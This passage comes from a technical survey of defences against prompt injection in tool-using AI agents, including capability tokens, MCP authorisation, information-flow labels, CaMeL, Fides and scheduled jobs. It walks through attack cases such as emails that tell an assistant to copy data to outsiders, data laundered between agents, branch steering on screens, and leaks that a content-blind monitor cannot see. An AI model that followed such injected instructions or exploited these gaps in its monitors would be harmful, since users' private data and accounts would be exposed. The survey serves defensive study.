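The limit that capabilities impose doesn't depend on the model's quality, which varies widely. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test in which 27 models read hostile instructions presented as part of their task. Cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading models.

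Narrowed tokens can also tightly limit what a compromised agent can do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled an agent that was doing part of a job for another agent. When the agents shared one broad credential, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. When each agent had a narrowed token, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents. Their result follows from the simulation's design, which matched every token exactly to its task, and real services rarely offer rights that narrow.

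Even tightly limited permissions can be misused. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) proves that a monitor can't prevent all such misuse if it checks only who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the type of data and the destination, but never the content. If the monitor allows a harmless message, it must also allow one that contains a secret but matches on those five attributes, because it can't tell them apart. An attacker can therefore extract data through any permitted destination that outsiders can read. For example, an agent that may comment on a public code repository could reveal an undisclosed security flaw in a comment.

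### Issuing capabilities before the mail arrives

Defenders of capabilities reasonably reply that trusted software can issue the capabilities from the user's request alone, because the request exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. The agent reads the stranger's email only after the capabilities are issued, so the email cannot add Bob.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built DelegateGuard on this idea. A trusted component turns the user's task into an initial grant, which specifies the permitted purpose, types of data, operations and destinations, and how many times agents may pass the grant on. An agent can give another agent part of its grant but never more than it has. A monitor outside the models checks every action.

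In the researchers' main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent hands the formatting to a second agent. The second agent receives permission to send its result only to the user. If an instruction hidden in the contract leads it to try to send clauses to an outside address, the monitor blocks the attempt because the agent's permission doesn't cover that address.

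The researchers tested five office workflows, such as sorting mail and reviewing code. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked runs, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. That mainly confirms that the monitor follows its rules, since each of these actions needed something outside the grant. A more informative test compared several defences on complete workflows with scripted agents:

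| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Block any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

All of DelegateGuard's leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the proper destination was a public comment. The fixed list did just as well on this measure. DelegateGuard blocked all ten of a separate group of cases, and the fixed list blocked none of them. In five of these cases an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination.

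The reply also depends heavily on the initial grant. When the researchers added a single outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked every ordinary task. Users would notice a missing operation on the first day, but they might never notice an extra destination.

DelegateGuard uses templates to produce the initial grant. Other systems match the meaning of the task to the available permissions, sometimes with a model. Zhou and Zhang cite CAPMAS, which combines this kind of matching with macaroons. The macaroons prevent anyone from widening the permissions later, but they can't correct a bad initial grant.

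Some requests also don't specify everything the assistant will need to access. If the supplier sends a link instead of an attachment, the system can't issue a capability for that page until the assistant has read the email. By then, untrusted text in the email may have influenced what the assistant asks for.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow each tool call when the agent proposes it. The agent states the call's purpose, and a policy engine outside the model checks the call and its purpose against rules written by a developer. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get one, the agent must already have obtained a token for checking the balance, and the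 recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request.

AgentCap was tested on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, chat and office work, and on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks that reach agents through the output of their tools. The table gives the percentages without and with AgentCap.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
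| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 69.9 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0.0 | 73.0 → 69.9 |

When not under attack, agents completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap than without it. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either changed only the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent, or used a value that the rules failed to protect.

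The tokens account for only part of these good results. In a separate test, a version that limited only how long tokens lasted and how often agents could use them let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that narrow tokens are not enough when an attacker can change the details of a legitimate action. The check on where the recipient came from, which is a form of data tracking, addresses this problem.

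The AgentCap evaluation used rules written by hand for each test, ran each condition once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap. But a model generated Progent's rules, so the difference may be due as much to who wrote the rules as to how the two systems enforce them.

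### Restrictions lost in translation

A capability limits damage only if it carries the limits the user had in mind. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, permission to send summary S to Alice became a credential for sending any mail. Adding the recipient to the credential would have helped, but not enough:

| What the system enforces | What the assistant can send | Example of a forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|
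| May send mail | Anything to anyone | S to Bob |
| May send mail to Alice | Anything to Alice | The user's tax records to Alice |
| May send S to Alice | S to Alice | None |

Only the last row meets their condition that the policy must allow every effect the implementation allows. To enforce that row, the mail service must check the recipient and the content, or another component must check them before the request reaches it.

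Software can check the condition only if the policy and the tool descriptions use fairly simple rules, the descriptions never understate what a call can affect, and no action can bypass the checks. If the policy limits a total or the order of events, the software must check whole sequences of actions.

Ben can't fully achieve what the last row describes. The user in Zhou and Zhang's example approves a finished summary, so the system can tie the permission to that exact text. Ben approved his morning job once, long before the assistant wrote most of the summaries, so he could fix the recipient but not the words.

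Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of widely used software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool may therefore also be letting the model choose the amount and the recipient.

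In a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain ran a fixed call that redirected a simulated merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A separate gate called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. The list has to come from a source the model can't influence, or an injection could change the list along with the call.

### Passing rights to other agents and services

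Restrictions are easy to lose when one program hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was read-only. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

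Many agents connect to tools and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth, in which a token carries scopes, or bundles of rights. Each token must be for one server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If Ben connects his assistant to a calendar service, that service can't reuse the token to get into his mail.

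Authorisation in MCP is optional, and tool servers that run on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from the surrounding system instead. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

MCP scopes also tend to accumulate, whereas a macaroon can only lose rights as it passes from program to program. If a token lacks a scope that an action needs, the server names the missing scope, and the agent's software requests a new token that covers it and every scope requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, presents this as a clarification in the July 2026 revision that helps with long tasks. It keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but an agent that needs to send mail once at 7:05 may still have permission to do so at 7:30, along with every other scope it has picked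 up.

According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the July revision has no way to narrow rights at each handover between agents and keeps no record of who delegated to whom. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance discusses confused deputies in proxy servers that stand between agents and other companies' services, but it doesn't address a model that reads a hostile email.

Some systems, such as MiniScope, give credentials to an intermediary that acts on the agent's behalf, rather than to the agent itself. This prevents the agent from leaking a password, but an intermediary that carries out whatever the agent asks is another confused deputy. SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. The intermediary performs only an operation that matches the description, so the user's limits still apply when it acts. An intermediary protects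 only the credentials it holds, so it would not have helped with the stray token at PocketOS.

AIP, Prakash's system, lets agents pass each other tokens with narrowed permissions. A user's software might issue a token that allows searching and email with a budget of $5. The main agent then adds a signed block that limits a research agent to searching and $1. The search service checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it. Each block must also include a reason for the handover, so the finished token records who passed what to whom, and why.

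Prakash tested AIP with 600 attempts to break its rules, 100 of each of six kinds, such as altering a token or using a tool outside its scope. AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed agents that delegated too many times or gave no reason. Checking a token took less than a millisecond. The tests covered only violations of the token's own rules, and Prakash states that AIP does not protect against misuse within the granted scope. For example, the research agent's token remains valid even if a hostile web page persuades the agent to search for the wrong thing.

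Narrowing each token doesn't necessarily preserve an overall limit either. AIP's budgets cap what each token may authorise, but the service that checks a token doesn't add up what the agents have spent. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item asks two other agents to buy it, giving each permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which the first to act reserves the purchase. Each agent must check the record and make the reservation in a single step, or both could find the purchase still available.

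## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Two permissions that are harmless separately can together allow a leak. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes how this happens on Android phones, where one app can read the user's Gmail credentials, another can use the internet, and together they can send the credentials out. Ben's assistant could leak his mail without a second app, because it has permission both to read his mail and to write to Alice.

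Ordinary access control checks reading and sending separately, so a mail server has no record of where the text of a message came from. Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching a label to each piece of data. It carries the label along when a program copies or transforms the data, and checks it before the data leaves the system or influences an important action. Dorothy Denning published the standard mathematical model in 1976, and it has since been applied to language models.

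### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read the data. An integrity label records how far the system can trust the sources that influenced it. In the simplest scheme, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use as their starting point, each label has two values:

public ⊑ secret

trusted ⊑ untrusted

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from left to right. Public data may go into a secret file, but not the reverse. Similarly, trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable, but untrusted data may not go where the system requires trusted data.

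If a program derives z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and mixing public and secret data gives secret data. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ben, Alice and a lawyer may read a contract, and Ben, Alice and a bank may read a loan agreement, only Ben and Alice may read a document based on both.

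Language models make data harder to track because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output. The safe assumption is that everything the model has read influenced everything it writes afterward. Once an assistant has read one email from a stranger and one private letter, all its later output must be treated as both untrusted and private, and these restrictions soon leave it able to do almost nothing.

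Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a call with important consequences only if the decision to make it, and any arguments that matter, came from trusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers.

Under the permitted-flow rule alone, a stranger's email could still cause the assistant to send something, but only to people already allowed to read it. The trusted-action rule alone would allow data to reach new people, but only if the decision to send it came from a trusted source.

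The rules would block a lot of ordinary work if they had no exceptions. Endorsement is an exception that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, Ben might check a supplier's email and tell the assistant to follow it. Declassification is an exception that allows restricted data to be released, such as when the assistant gives Alice a summary of Ben's private mail.

### A plan written before the mail is opened

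*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system builds on this idea. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after what he considered two and a half years of very little progress.

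Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program for the whole job before anyone opens an email or web page.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever a tool returns in a variable, which the planner never sees.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the program passes the variable to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
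4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on, and carries their labels along.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the security policy. If the call breaks a rule, the interpreter can block it or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm.

Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds even if malicious text in the data controls the quarantined model's output.

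The planner has to write code that handles each tool's output without seeing an example, so the tool descriptions must specify the exact format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to both benchmarks they used.

For Ben's morning job, the planner might write this program, in which `ask` calls the quarantined model:

```
mail     = read_new_mail()
invoices = ask("Find the attached invoices", mail)
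create_files("Invoices", invoices)
page     = open_page("supplier.example/prices")
old      = read_saved_prices()
changes  = ask("List the price changes", page, old)
summary  = ask("Write a short summary", mail, changes)
send_mail(to=address_book("Alice"), text=summary)
```

The interpreter would give the values these labels:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's address | Ben's address book | Trusted | Ben, Alice |
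| `mail` | Anyone who writes to Ben | Untrusted | Ben |
| `invoices` | `mail` | Untrusted | Ben |
| `page` | Supplier's site, including customer reviews | Untrusted | Ben, supplier |
| `old` | Earlier versions of the page | Untrusted | Ben, supplier |
| `changes` | `page` and `old` | Untrusted | Ben, supplier |
| `summary` | `mail` and `changes` | Untrusted | Ben |

Two of the calls release private data to Alice. One sends her the summary, and the other puts invoices in a folder she can open. She isn't a permitted reader of either, so the permitted-flow rule would block both calls. But Ben asked for these releases, and the policy can include a declassification rule that allows them if the decision to make the calls, the folder and the recipient all come from trusted data. Here all three come from Ben's request and his address book.

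If the mail includes the stranger's instruction to copy Bob, the instruction is just part of the value `mail`, because the planner has already finished the program. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model when it writes the summary, but that model cannot send anything, and the last line still sends the summary only to Alice.

The policy check matters when an address comes from the mail itself. If Ben had asked the assistant to acknowledge every invoice, the program would have to take each recipient's address from an untrusted email. A rule that recipients must be trusted would then make the interpreter stop and ask him.

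Separating the planner from the quarantined model also helps with privacy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) suggests running the planner on a company's servers and the quarantined model on the user's own machine. The company would then see Ben's request but not his mail.

### Fides and the choice to look

CaMeL's planner has to write a program that covers every case in advance. If the supplier sends a link instead of an attachment and the program has no branch for links, the assistant can't file the invoice. Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, avoids this by calling the planner again before each action.

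Fides hides a tool result in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the label of the planner's context more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to other tools or to a quarantined model without seeing its contents. The planner can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

A third option is to restrict the quarantined model's output to a fixed set of answers. Ben's planner could use it to check whether the invoice is an attachment or a link, and accept only one of those two words. Fides includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can let an untrusted choice between two words influence an action while refusing untrusted free text. This is a limited form of endorsement. A single word can hardly carry an instruction, but it can still determine a decision that its source had no right to make,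 as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the confidential draft.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further in this direction. The model that handles untrusted data may keep its tools, but the labels restrict which calls it can make after it reads any.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful attacks in separate runs. "Rules" means the system enforced the label policies.

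| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Fides, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| Fides, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

(The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.)

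The rules stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Under these rules, Fides completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, but still far fewer than the unprotected agent. Averaged over the four groups, the completion rate was 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for Fides with rules. Part of this drop occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names. With o1, a later reasoning model, Fides's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

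The rest of the loss is harder to avoid, because some tasks depend on what the agent reads. These made up 43.8% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to open a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Fides blocks this because the planner's context becomes untrusted once it has read the file. Blocking it is correct under the rules, since the system cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

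### Planning around the restrictions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Published tests had put the loss at up to 30% of tasks, but they required the protected agent to work alone and let the unprotected one act without restriction. In practice, many agents stop for approval before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without approvals.

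The Prudentia agent uses the same enforcement as Fides but gives the planner the rule that applies to each tool and shows how restrictive the planner's context has become. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then look for another route, such as sending everything before reading anything untrusted.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a list of ten things to do. If the agent simply opens it, each of the ten actions needs approval. If the user endorses the email first, one decision covers them all. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

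| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals or endorsements in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent with labels and rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without human approval as the ordinary agent did with a person approving every request. This is good evidence that much of the earlier shortfall came from poor planning and weaker models. On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked all attacks, while attacks hijacked an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, the WASP tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to base a decision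 on untrusted text.

The comparison with approvals is less favourable if the approver is automatic, because that also interrupts people less, though without a guarantee. One endorsement is also a bigger decision than one approval, because a user who endorses an email without noticing an instruction in it lets that instruction direct every later step. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people answer correctly, but the experiments with Claude Code's users give little reason to expect this. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer declassification in the same way, because whether to release private data depends too much on the particular recipient and occasion.

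Planning also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with labels alone, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with Fides and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

Another 2026 system, APPA, is designed to let a task continue after a rule has blocked it. Zhou and Zhang report that APPA continues the work in isolated branches and that the policy determines how the agent may recover.

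### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, because each treats the agent that calls it as its user.

In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A main agent got the data from a database agent. The database contained an instruction from an attacker, which these two agents kept in variables, so it didn't affect their plans. But the main agent put the summary into its written request to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent sent the applicants' data to an outside address as well as to Julie. Every agent had followed its own rules, and the notification agent had permission to send email.

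Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in almost any hierarchy of agents where one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent can call another agent, it can include the tool's result in its request. If there is an agent above it, the higher agent can include the lower agent's first answer in a second request. The proof assumes only that users can ask for tasks in which one call uses the result of another.

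Multi-CaMeL splits each request into two parts. The receiving planner sees a written instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, while the data travels separately in variables that keep their labels. The interpreter enforces this separation.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
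|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newest models have little room to improve on this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in the large public competition described earlier, at least one attack succeeded against every model tested.

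The drop in completed tasks is clearer on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Models that plan better seem to lose less from having to write the whole program in advance.

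Most failures still came from that requirement. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued as normal.

### Rules for a chain of calls

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues presented in January 2026, tracks data as it moves from tool to tool instead of labelling every value. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to all programs and they cannot relax it. Operating systems have used this approach for decades to keep a compromised program from giving away its own files.

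In SEAgent, each agent, tool and database has fixed attributes, such as whether it handles private data. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of who called what and where the results went. The policy describes patterns in this graph and specifies whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user when one appears. Ben could have a rule that blocks any path from his inbox to an outside website, however many steps lie between them. A rule on single tool calls, like Progent's, would check only the visit to the website, without the steps that led to it.

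Ji and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smart home. A guest is allowed to leave messages for the owner, and the owner's assistant is allowed to unlock the front door. If the assistant reads a guest's message and then unlocks the door, both calls are within its permissions. SEAgent can forbid the path from the message to the lock. It tracks such paths across several agents and through long conversations.

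In tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, SEAgent stopped all attacks. On API-Bank, which tests ordinary tool use, it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an older design that gives each app its own isolated model, completed up to 34% fewer. On a multi-agent benchmark from Amazon Web Services, SEAgent raised the success rate by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. These improvements probably come from selecting which parts of a long conversation each agent receives, rather than from the access rules.

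Fixed attributes are easier to maintain than a label on every value, but coarser. SEAgent treats a newsletter and a letter from Ben's doctor alike because both come from the mail tool. A rule strict enough for the letter would also block harmless uses of the newsletter, unless Ben's mail were divided among several tools.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request. This definition would cover deleting PocketOS's database. But SEAgent can't determine that set, and its design assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input leads them to.

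### When the tools are clicks

All these systems work best with tools whose effects are clear from their names and arguments, such as `send_mail`. Christodorescu and colleagues identify this as a key assumption of CaMeL and Fides. An agent that operates a screen has only clicks and keystrokes. Checks on HTTP requests can make up for this in a browser, but desktop applications have no equivalent.

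Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, and a quarantined model identifies which situation applies from the screen. These programs are much larger. AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for desktop tasks averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half the steps never ran.

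The evaluation used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks. The protected version solved 31 of those 109 on its first attempt and 62 within five. An agent limited to one attempt would therefore lose most of its usefulness, at least with the models of late 2025. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model that read the screen.

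The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the full history to the planner before every step.

Control-flow integrity also protects less when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In one test, the quarantined model mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker controlled. The system allowed the click because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false data leads the program down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but each check failed against some attacks. Ordinary CaMeL programs can have the same weakness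 if untrusted data determines which of two branches runs and one of them does harm.

### What correct labels cannot catch

Neither labels nor Meta's Rule of Two stops a stranger's email from distorting the summary Alice reads. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The policy could also require the message's text to be trusted, but no summary of a stranger's email would meet that requirement. Alice would be safer if the message showed which email each figure came from, so she could check before paying.

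An agent's actions can also leak information, even if no private text leaves. Suppose Ben's assistant opens a lender's website only when his mail contains an overdue bill. The lender learns something about Ben's finances from the visit. Fides doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only direct copying of data. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reply in *The LLMbda Calculus* that these indirect leaks can carry a lot of data, particularly in agents, where text easily becomes instructions. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss that a value depends on the program not having taken a particular branch. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

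Small disclosures can also add up over many runs. GAAP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks.

Labels also don't correct a model's mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the untrusted description of each payment, and GPT-4o flagged one payment as suspicious based on its amount and changed the password without reading the description. No rule blocked the change, because the planner's context contained only trusted data.

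The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. This allows a clear test of the enforcement, but in real use nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will choose. A mail server can verify which domain a message came from, so the domain field might be labeled trusted and the message text untrusted. Someone has to make these decisions for every tool, and a wrong "trusted" label lets an instruction through without any warning. Labels that are too strict are also a problem because they spread to everything derived from the data. Some researchers try to limit the spread by finding which inputs influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone.

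Writing the policies may be less work than it seems, because Kolluri and colleagues consider the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules sufficient for most practical cases. Developers would mainly have to decide which tools are consequential and which send data out. The lists of permitted readers are harder to write because they depend on the people involved. A company may already have these lists in its document system, but Ben would have to decide whether Alice may see a supplier's complaint, a medical bill or a letter about her own salary.

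Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no data policies because any choice would have been arbitrary, and Foerster and colleagues also ran it without them. Their results show how well a fixed plan resists injected instructions, but not how well the labels prevent leaks or how many tasks the policies would block. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that let software calculate how each new rule changes an agent's overall privileges. Ben could then add a rule for Alice and see at once what else it allowed.

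## Scheduled work, standing grants and revocation

Ben wrote his instruction once, and his assistant has acted on it every morning since. The instruction gave the assistant a standing grant, which is a permission that stays valid for future actions the user will not be asked about. Ben knew who kept his accounts and what was in his inbox when he set up the job, but he knows less about the mornings that follow.

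### How a run starts

Unix systems have started programs on a timetable since the 1970s. A program called cron keeps a table for each user, in which Ben's entry might be:

`0 7 * * * /Users/ben/bin/morning-assistant`

The five fields give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means "any", so cron starts the assistant at seven every day with the rights of Ben's account. macOS mainly uses launchd, which reads a settings file for each job. Windows Task Scheduler stores an account with each task and can run the task even when that user is logged out. All three check that a user is allowed to add a job when the user adds it. When the job runs, they apply the account's ordinary permissions but cannot check whether Ben still wants it.

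Always-on agents add their own scheduler. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, launchd runs its central program, the Gateway, on a Mac. The Gateway keeps its own list of jobs, so Ben could use launchd to stop all of OpenClaw but not to stop an individual job.

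OpenClaw's *Automations* lists several ways to start a job, including a set time, new mail in a Gmail account and a web request from another program. *Heartbeat migration* explains that OpenClaw's setup also creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. Older versions used a special "heartbeat" for this. The check is now an ordinary job that the owner can edit or delete, and restarting the Gateway does not restore it after deletion.

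Commercial agents offer similar features. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of an hourly Gmail check for delivered packages. Claude Code can run scheduled tasks on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers.

### What an unattended run may do

The documentation for Claude Code and OpenClaw describes three different answers to a prompt that nobody is there to see:

| Where the job runs | What a run may use | If it needs an approval and nobody is there |
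|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, user's computer | Whatever the task's permission mode and the user's saved "allow" rules permit | It waits until someone opens the session and answers |
| Claude Code, cloud | The chosen code repositories, network access and connected services | A classifier decides most cases; the remaining prompts wait |
| OpenClaw | The tools stored with the job, within the computer's rules for shell commands | It waits if an approval app is connected; otherwise OpenClaw refuses at once |

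For scheduled tasks on the user's computer, Anthropic recommends that the user first run the task by hand and choose "always allow" at each permission prompt. Later runs then skip most of these prompts. This works well if later runs resemble the first. If a supplier sends a link for the first time, for example, the assistant may meet a new prompt and stall, which is inconvenient but safer than guessing. Some tools prompt on every call, so a task that uses one stalls on every run.

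Cloud tasks start with broader access because Anthropic includes all of the user's connected services by default, with permission to read and write. It advises removing any the task doesn't need. Whatever the task does through those services appears under the user's name. A saved prompt tells Claude what to do, but it doesn't count as the user approving what the task does when it runs, because it shows only that an authorised session stored it earlier.

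A cloud run can also be marked "Succeeded" without having done its job, because the label means only that the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear only in the transcript, so Ben would have to open it to find out whether Alice got her summary.

In OpenClaw, the tools available to a job depend on who created it. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* states that a job the agent creates gets at most the tools the agent had at that moment, and the agent cannot add more later. A job the owner creates has no such limit unless the owner sets one. Owners can also schedule a fixed shell command, which runs without a model and skips the agent's approval rules.

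The refusal in the table applies only if the owner has turned approvals on. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default is to run commands outside a sandbox without asking.

### The right to schedule

Permission to "add a run" differs in kind from permission to "send mail", because one approval allows many later runs. An access matrix records both the same way, with "add a run" as one entry in the scheduler's column. A daily job runs 365 times a year, and a half-hourly one 17,520 times. Each run involves mail, prices and people that nobody had seen when the user approved the job.

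Access checks on each later run limit what that run can reach. OpenClaw, for example, limits jobs created by the agent and applies current account and model permissions when a job runs, whatever the job's saved settings. Scheduling still adds authority, because authority also covers what a program can bring about, which depends on how long it can keep acting. If a hostile email misleads an assistant that can only act now, Ben can stop it by ending the session. If the assistant can also schedule jobs, it can act again on Tuesday, after he has closed the window and deleted the email. If a job can create other jobs, those can keep running after Ben deletes the original.

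The right to schedule jobs therefore needs its own limits. Ben should be able to decide who may create jobs, how often they run, when they end and whether a job may create other jobs.

Alice's change of job shows why the checks on each run are not enough. Suppose she leaves in March to work for Ben's supplier, and Ben has always written to her private address. At seven the next morning, every check passes:

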